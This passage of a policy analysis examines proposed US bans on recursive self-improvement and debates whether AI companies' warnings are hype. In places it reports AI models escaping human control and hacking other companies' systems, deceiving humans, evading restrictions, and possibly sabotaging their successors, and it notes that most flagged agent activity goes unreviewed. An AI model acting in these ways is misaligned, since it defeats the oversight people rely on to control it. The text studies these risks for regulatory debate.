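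The case for limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period depends on rapid progress, but not on progress that keeps accelerating. A single 3.6-fold speed-up might be enough to justify such a limit. If Lambert is right that progress is linear, a limit set well above the current pace would rarely apply and would do little good or harm. Emergency powers that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins would be useful only if an explosion is possible and its start can be detected.

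The objection is strongest against measures that would restrict research now because of where it might lead. A state that used the power in California's recommendations to cap recursive self-improvement before any acceleration had appeared would be relying on the forecast, including its claims that r is above 1 after allowing for compute, that very large numbers of AI researchers can work together, and that something can reliably replace human judgment about what to try next.

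## Whether a rule would catch ordinary tools and open research

A bill before the US Senate, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), would prohibit AI systems that have any of six listed traits. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, unveiled it in September 2026. The first trait is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", as Del Schlangen quotes it in the libertarian magazine Reason. Schlangen and other critics think the bill is far too broad, and Schlangen argues that it would outlaw AI already in use.

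### What the Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

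The bill calls the six traits "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Besides automating AI research, they include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Having any one of them makes a system illegal. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement (RSI) once and never defines it.

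The ban would prohibit any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying these systems, whether inside or outside a company. Including internal deployment would close a gap in California's law, which does not count a model as deployed if the company keeps it to itself. The ban on possession goes much further, because it would cover a university that stores a copy of such a model on its own computers or a hobbyist who has downloaded one.

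In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. They compared these with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer that knew its model might well be able to automate AI research could therefore commit the crime without intending the model to do so.

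In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors justify these measures by citing admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had recently escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also quote the three companies' earlier promises to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. They argue that the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

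### Whether models already in use would be illegal

Schlangen's case relies on the sponsors' description of current AI. When they introduced the bill, they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. He concludes that the bill would outlaw today's models if the sponsors are right about what those models can do.

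The conclusion depends on what it means to automate "the process" of AI research. If a court took this to mean any part of the process, current models would easily qualify, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase by November 2026. Much older and simpler programs might qualify too. But the phrase could also mean the whole process, from choosing a question to approving the final training run, which no current model automates. Prosecutors would then have to show that a model greatly accelerated research, and argue over how much acceleration is enough.

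A court could also disagree with the sponsors about current models, because a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means. The phrase "could lead to" might help some defendants, since a program that tunes a few settings is very unlikely to lead to superintelligence. American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Schlangen's reading is plausible but not certain. Companies and universities would still have to decide before any court had ruled, and with 20 years in prison at stake, many would probably give up a model they had a good chance of keeping lawfully.

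The sponsors might accept much of Schlangen's conclusion. They believe that developers have already lost control of their models, so a law that left every current model alone would miss the danger they describe. But Sanders has argued publicly that it is irresponsible to let the companies make their products even more advanced. That argument supports halting the next generation of models, but it doesn't justify imprisoning someone for possessing an existing model that they use for other purposes. Under the September summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let people keep modified versions. The ability to automate AI research would be hard to remove, because a model that writes good software can usually write it for AI research too.

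Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. Yet medicine and AI research increasingly use the same models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that researchers in many scientific fields are looking for ways to speed up their work with AI. A general-purpose model that writes data-analysis code for a cancer laboratory can also write training code for an AI company. The ban depends on what a model can do, so it makes no difference that the laboratory only studies cancer.

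Small changes in wording could also decide whether a product is legal. The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the early wording might have covered Astra. The bill unveiled three weeks later defines superintelligence as exceeding human ability, which would exclude AGI, although an AGI system might still have one of the precursor traits.

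Gary Marcus opposed the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence as soon as its sponsors announced it. He had earlier accused Anthropic of passing off faster coding as self-improvement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and feared that authoritarians could exploit the uncertainty. He also thought they focused too much on hypothetical risks and too little on current ones. Marcus supports regulation in general. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary.

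Some people who share the sponsors' fears were also cautious. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". The think tank ITIF (2026) objected mainly that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits.

### Attempts at a narrower ban

Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, the day after METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that Congress should pass a "skinny bill" to stop RSI from continuing unchecked until people have better control of the situation. He thought it might attract Republican support.

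When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, however, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Reason. That bill doesn't define RSI, so a narrower bill couldn't borrow a definition from it. The closest it comes is the trait about automating or accelerating AI research, which covers much more than RSI. A narrower bill that reused this wording would drop the new department and the general pause but keep the part that could catch ordinary tools.

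Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, has proposed a ban based on what models do rather than what they could do. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act from a summary he gave CNBC in late September. The act would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Stan had not seen the bill, so the legal wording may differ.

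The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license model training and deployment, set standards for kill switches and isolated test environments, and regulate the advanced chips these companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

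For ordinary users, Khanna's approach has two clear advantages over the Senate bill. The penalty for deployment would require knowledge, so ignoring a risk would not be enough to incur it. The ban would also target self-improvement itself, so it would not cover a student who used a capable model for homework. But Stan reports no definition of recursive self-improvement, and much of the effect of Khanna's bill would depend on one.

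*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) shows how hard it would be to write a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Lorica asks whether it counts as RSI when someone uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or when the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but supporters of a ban would face the same questions.

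Lorica would distinguish a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. An agent that fixes a bug in a data-cleaning program makes a bounded improvement, while one that finds a better way to choose experiments may improve everything that comes afterwards. But many useful changes do some of both. For example, a program that makes training slightly faster is a bounded improvement that also speeds up every later experiment that uses it.

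### Four definitions applied to six activities

A regulator could also ask how much of the research AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of automation, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL3, agents do large chunks of the work under close direction from people, who still make the decisions and put the pieces together. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its research and development work is at AL3 or above. The 26% that Claude leads would presumably be at AL4.

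Another option is to measure acceleration. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase came from using AI in research and development. A law could impose duties once a company's rate of progress had doubled in this way.

Any of these definitions would have to deal with forms of automation that long predate current AI agents. One is hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many combinations of training settings, such as how much a model changes after each error, and keeps the best one. Neural architecture search does the same for a model's structure. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others, which is a limited form of AI designing AI.

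AI can also improve the low-level code that tells chips how to carry out a model's calculations. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one piece of this code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini had helped, in a small way, to speed up the training of its own successors.

The table shows how the four definitions apply to these activities and three others, assuming that the automation rule covers work above AL3, where AI leads.

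| Activity | Senate bill: capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Khanna's summary: self-improvement, or changing its own goals or controls | Automation scale: AI leads the work | Measured rate: progress has doubled, mostly because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hyperparameter search | Arguable; it automates one step | No | No | Not by itself |
| A student's coding assistant | Yes, if the underlying model has the capacity | No | No, while the student directs it | No |
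| Neural architecture search | Arguable; it automates a design step | Probably not; the search program itself stays the same | No; people set the goal and the limits | Not by itself |
| AI-optimised chip code | Probably, for the system that writes the code | Unclear; the code helps to train the next model | Depends on who directs the work | Not by itself |
| A frontier developer's team of research agents | Very probably | Unclear while people direct the agents | Yes, for the work that agents lead | Yes, on METR's estimate for Anthropic |
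| A model that trains its successor unaided | Yes | Yes, if building a successor counts as self-improvement | Yes, at AL5 | Only if progress speeds up |

The Senate bill's definition does not easily distinguish a student from a frontier developer, because both may be using the same model. Supporters could defend this by pointing out that evaluators can test a model's capacity before anyone misuses it, while a rule based on use might come too late if a company could turn a coding assistant into a team of researchers overnight. That is a good reason to test capable models and to watch where companies use them in large numbers, but a much weaker reason to punish everyone who has one.

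Khanna's wording does not cover ordinary tools, but it is unclear whether it covers what most worries supporters, a large team of agents working under loose human direction. If RSI requires that no human take part, a company could avoid the ban by having someone briefly approve each stage. Human review is already limited in places. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. They also argue that a misaligned agent could sabotage its successors long before AI research became fully autonomous. A definition of RSI narrow enough to exclude every useful tool would probably apply only after much of this danger had appeared.

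The automation scale separates the cases better, but someone would have to decide how to measure the share of research that is automated. The result could differ greatly depending on whether a company counted tasks, working hours or lines of code. Each company currently chooses its own metrics, so Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards body to set common ones. The scale also doesn't measure the size of the operation. A student who lets an agent run an entire course project could reach AL4 on a single laptop, while a company with thousands of agents under close supervision would remain at AL3.

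A rule that covered decisions rather than all research work would avoid part of this problem. Pistillo and colleagues separate carrying out the work from reviewing it and deciding what happens next, and they find that companies have automated decisions least. Senior staff still approve expensive training runs and new model releases. A law could require a named person to keep making those decisions. It would not affect hyperparameter search or coding assistants, and an inspector could check compliance fairly easily. But it would do little good if that person approved whatever the agents recommended.

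The measured rate excludes ordinary tools because it applies to a company's overall progress. But it compares each company with its own past rate, so it can treat equally fast companies differently. If one company's models used to double in capability every eight months and now double every four, mostly because of AI, that company would meet the test. A rival whose models had always doubled every four months would not. The test could also miss a model that trained its successor without help but took years to do it. Supporters who worry mainly about speed might accept that gap, but those who worry about oversight could not.

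### Thresholds based on compute and revenue

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by limiting a rule to the largest developers. California's SB 53 does this with its threshold of 10^26 training operations. Engineers often estimate C, the number of operations a training run needs, with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, a little below the threshold.

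A university with 100 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 79 years to carry out 10^26 operations. A compute threshold at this level would therefore exempt almost all academic research and most small firms. A company can also estimate before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold.

A threshold based on training compute may also exempt some of the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. One model above the threshold is still enough to bring a company under SB 53, but Kaplan's statement suggests that a company could reach the frontier without ever training such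 a model. He added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude had typically been too high, so regulators can't rely on outside estimates to decide who is covered.

A fixed threshold will probably become less useful as software improves. If efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the figure that Chan and colleagues use, developers will need about 40 times less compute in two years to train an equally capable model. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 2.5 × 10^24, and the university with 100 chips could train it in about two years. The university would probably gain less, because some efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs. Even so, lawmakers would eventually have to choose between exempting powerful models and lowering the threshold to a level that universities and small firms could reach.

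Training compute is also a poor guide to research automation. A company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies of it as researchers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. None of that work counts towards a model's training compute.

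A better threshold might count all the compute a company uses for AI research in a year, including its experiments and research agents. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and this total would separate a frontier developer from a university even if both used the same model. It would also exempt a student running an agent on a laptop from the automation rule. Companies would have an incentive to label research as product development or divide it among subsidiaries, so the law would also need accounting rules.

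SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts young companies from the law's heavier duties. But it would exempt a start-up with no product, even one that has raised billions of dollars and automated nearly all of its research. It could also exempt a company that keeps its best models for itself. A threshold based on spending on AI research would more closely match what supporters want to regulate, and it would still exclude most small firms.

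California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for developers who modified such models. Critics in universities and the open-source community feared that it would discourage companies from sharing their models. The legislature narrowed the bill's shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. In his veto message, Governor Newsom raised nearly the opposite objection, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures strengthen Newsom's point, although they do not show that the smaller Claude models are as dangerous as the larger ones.

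### The effect on open research

Academic researchers would be most exposed under a ban that applies to any person and covers possession. Many study neural architecture search or build small research agents to see where they fail. Others test whether a model would sabotage its successor, which requires a model capable of helping to build one. If the Sanders-Casar bill covers these systems, it would restrict some of the people best placed to find out how dangerous research automation is. It would also leave governments more dependent on AI companies for evidence.

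A licence for researchers could reduce the damage. American law already lets registered scientists work with dangerous pathogens and with drugs that are otherwise illegal. But scientists know when they are handling anthrax, while a graduate student may be unable to tell whether a new model can greatly accelerate AI research. Someone would have to test each model and publish the result. An earlier federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. A public list of covered systems from a programme like that would give universities much clearer notice than a general description of a trait.

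Small firms would have less to fear from Khanna's bill if it applied only to the four companies Stan names. But a fixed list would soon be out of date, and this one omits Meta, whose models the Senate bill's sponsors cite as examples of lost control. If the agency extended its licences and insurance requirements to every company that trains a capable model, the fixed costs would burden the smallest companies most.

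Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, raise a harder problem because a developer that releases one can't supervise its users or take the model back. The sponsors' early summary of the Senate bill also defined superintelligence to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the banned level of ability. Under that definition, every open-weight developer would have to predict what strangers might do with its model. Cautious developers might stop publishing models, and universities would then lose systems they can inspect and alter freely.

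Supporters can answer that this is why the rules should apply before release. If an open-weight model could run an AI research programme by itself, no later law could reliably stop people from using it. This argument is strong for a model with that ability, but it doesn't justify the same treatment for a model that only writes code well. Compute would also limit what most users could do with a downloaded model, since few of them could run 30,000 agents.

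### Conditions in place of a ban

The harm a broad definition does depends on the duty attached to it. A company covered by mistake would spend a few days on paperwork if the law required only a short annual report, but would have to give up its model if the law were a criminal ban. Supporters could therefore use a broad definition for reporting and reserve licences or limits for the few companies whose agents lead a large share of the research.

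Marcus prefers conditions to a permanent ban. He recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let people keep developing narrow tools, and systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers could go beyond that only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it would set companies a high standard and give them a reason to do the safety research needed to meet it, whereas only an act of Congress could lift a permanent ban.

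Aguirre's wording would protect most universities and small firms without a compute threshold, and its cutoff would move automatically as the frontier advanced. However, regulators would have to know where the frontier was, which is difficult when the most capable models may exist only inside companies. His conditions also apply to each system's ability separately, so a company could comply while running many thousands of slightly weaker agents as researchers, unless the authority judged the whole group as one system.

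Lorica favours a more specific condition, that developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. This would apply to one decision inside a frontier developer and would not affect students or other users. He doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough, and asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals that a model should spend three to nine months in public use before a company can use it for internal research. The public doesn't have access to a developer's research tools and training systems, so public use might reveal little about what the model would do with them.

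## The objection that the warnings serve AI companies

Some of the most prominent calls for rules on AI research automation come from Anthropic, which would have to follow them. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names automated research and development as one of four risks that governments should address, because it could amplify the other three. Companies usually resist regulation of their own work, so critics ask what Anthropic gains. Many answer that a warning about self-improving AI is also an advertisement, since a system that might escape human control must be very powerful.

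### Three claims about hype

Critics often call the warnings "hype", a word that covers three separate claims.

One version of the objection is that AI companies exaggerate what their models can do. Critics would need evidence from outside the companies to support this, such as measurements that fall short of the published figures or a record of failed predictions. Internal documents in which staff doubted the public claims would be stronger evidence.

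Critics also claim that a law based on the warnings would make the companies' exaggerations more credible, because investors and customers might take a statute from Congress on self-improving AI as official confirmation that such AI exists or is close. This could happen only if the companies had exaggerated. Critics would also have to show that people treat being covered by the law as proof of ability, for instance by finding developers that advertise their regulated status.

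The remaining claim is that the rules would protect the companies already in the lead. The relevant evidence is whether compliance costs are harder for small or new firms to bear, and whether the leading companies support rules of that kind while opposing others. Whether the warnings are true makes no difference here, because a company can use a real danger to get rules that suit it, or exaggerate a danger and end up with rules that hurt it.

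### From "criti-hype" to the extinction statement

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued that many critics of technology accept an industry's claims about how powerful its products are and merely present the promised effects as threats. He called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

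Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg has exaggerated Meta's ability to make people buy things to investors, as if the company owned a "mind-control ray". By Vinsel's reasoning, a critic who warns the public about this ability is repeating Meta's sales pitch.

In May 2023 the leaders of the AI industry began issuing the warnings themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it. In a podcast that drew on Vinsel's essay, Vice described the claim that technologies like AI could ruin everyone as "what people tell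 you when they're selling something".

The statement also required very little of its signatories. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Altman had criticised an earlier open letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The 22-word statement he signed was no more nuanced, but it didn't mention a pause.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has explained how such a warning could help AI companies profit. He told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He summed up their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on the company.

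### Anthropic's June essay and the share listing

The critics' best example is *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successors could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and that the world would benefit from the option to slow or pause frontier development.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. Favaro and Clark compared this to arms control, but conceded that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

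The essay appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A recent funding round had valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

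Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He believed that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it. If he is right that there will be no slowdown, Anthropic gave up nothing by making its conditional offer. He also saw little to worry about and, like Gary Marcus, thought the essay's coding figures showed a helpful tool, not "a great leap".

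Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, posted that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Techzine called the essay's figures loose data points that showed no clear path from chatbots to self-improvement. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about how a slowdown would work or about the charge that it had overstated its systems' abilities.

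Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic had updated its prospectus twice that month. It first said that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy, which concerns AI research automation doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold.

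*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two documents can both be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic announced a milestone based on a forecast nine days before its shares went on sale.

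### How much a motive proves

Anthropic had an obvious motive to make its technology sound powerful. That is a reason to give its claims less weight, but they could still be true.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that a company with nothing to gain would warn of the danger 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A warning from that company should raise the estimate to about 67%. A company that profits from alarm might issue the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If the company were equally likely to issue the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

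Critics who point to the motive are therefore right that lawmakers should give little weight to Anthropic's word alone. But the critics need other evidence to show that the company exaggerated, and some evidence published since June suggests the opposite. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's November report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while the company was still saying that it might do so soon. Cotra works at METR, but not on the project behind the report.

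The timing of the June essay is suspicious, but Anthropic didn't invent the warning for its investors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company warned in 2023 that using advanced AI in AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks. The institute also cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation in which Anthropic promoted a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The company has therefore been both warning about this ability and promoting it for at least three years. That is consistent with cynicism, but also with a sincere belief that the ability is both valuable and dangerous.

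The prospectus is harder to interpret than a blog post. American investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a reason to be accurate. But they are more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one that never materialised, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The statement about the threshold is partly a legal precaution, though investors might also find it exciting.

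Company leaders may also be sincere and wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, a company could exaggerate even if everyone in it is honest.

Amodei's own account of recruiting supports the critics' view that a cautious image has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media, though he presents all this as a way to spread good practices through the industry.

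Sceptics of the warnings can have commercial motives too. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

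### Warnings from outside the companies

People with nothing to sell also repeat the warnings, which they would have little reason to do if the warnings were only marketing. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, signed it, and the institute published its own condemnation the same day. Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

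Tegmark, Aguirre and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that self-improving AI could be catastrophic. Tegmark was not trying to raise Anthropic's share price when he asked investors whether the return on its shares was worth risking the lives of people they love.

The statement is much weaker evidence of how many people share this belief, because it attributes the warning to Anthropic without confirming or denying it. People could sign it if they thought the company was exaggerating, or if they thought the danger was real and the company was reckless. Gary Marcus signed, as did Giansiracusa, who had said five months earlier that he saw no cause for concern. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the coalition included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories also have competing businesses, such as Igor Babuschkin,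 who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Outside critics are also less independent of Anthropic than they may seem. In June the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) took *When AI builds itself* at face value and said that humanity was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence". The institute's November condemnation of Anthropic relied on the company's prospectus and its figure for how much code Claude writes. This is very close to what Vinsel meant by criti-hype. The institute has its own reasons for fearing self-improvement, since it had worried about advanced AI for years before Anthropic existed, but much of its evidence that self-improvement is near comes from Anthropic.

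Employees who resign have seen more of the evidence firsthand. In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Newport, 2026, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at frontier developers since 2023.

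Some of the people who gave these warnings risked more than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter kept their jobs, and 533 of the first 1,134 worked at Anthropic, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who resigned from OpenAI amid disputes over safety, later founded a rival company.

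People at AI companies and critics of those companies have both written research in favour of regulation. Jack Clark co-wrote both Anthropic's June essay and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so a lawmaker shouldn't treat the two as independent evidence. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also co-wrote the paper. But Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study of gaps in the rules on internal deployment, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the study based on interviews with AI researchers, both signed the statement against Anthropic. The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use come from outside the companies, and a reader can check them without trusting any of the authors.

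### What caution has cost Anthropic

Statements alone prove little, so both sides look at what companies have given up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Fortune (2026) quoted Jared Kaplan as saying at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. The revised policy promised transparency and a safety effort to match competitors', but it bound the company much less tightly.

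On 30 November Amodei announced a bigger sacrifice, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its trained parameters. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

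The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic did not stop its other research. Staff and agents can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when the training run begins.

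Amodei's six weeks and Lifland's two to three days measure different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, even if the most dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as before. So the delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still do very little for safety.

Anthropic may not have sacrificed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant pretence. No public evidence settles the question, but outside evaluators might be able to answer it, since Anthropic has begun giving them access similar to an employee's.

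Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who thinks the danger is grave, compared it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, which would make the waits total 12 weeks. Lifland, who was less scornful, estimated that the same wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

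Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. At that price, the rise was worth roughly $130 billion. Critics could take this as proof that caution is profitable. But investors might have been responding to something else, such as a lower risk of an accident, and one morning's trading can't show why Amodei made the decision.

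Anthropic's largest setback this year was imposed by the government. On 10 June Amodei complained that AI policy was moving too slowly. Two days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to disable them for all customers worldwide, according to The Next Web. Parekh puts the interruption at twenty days. The government cited a technique for getting around one model's safeguards, so Anthropic's warnings may not have influenced the decision. Still, a company that tells a government its products are dangerous risks the government acting on that warning.

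### Whether a law would certify the claims

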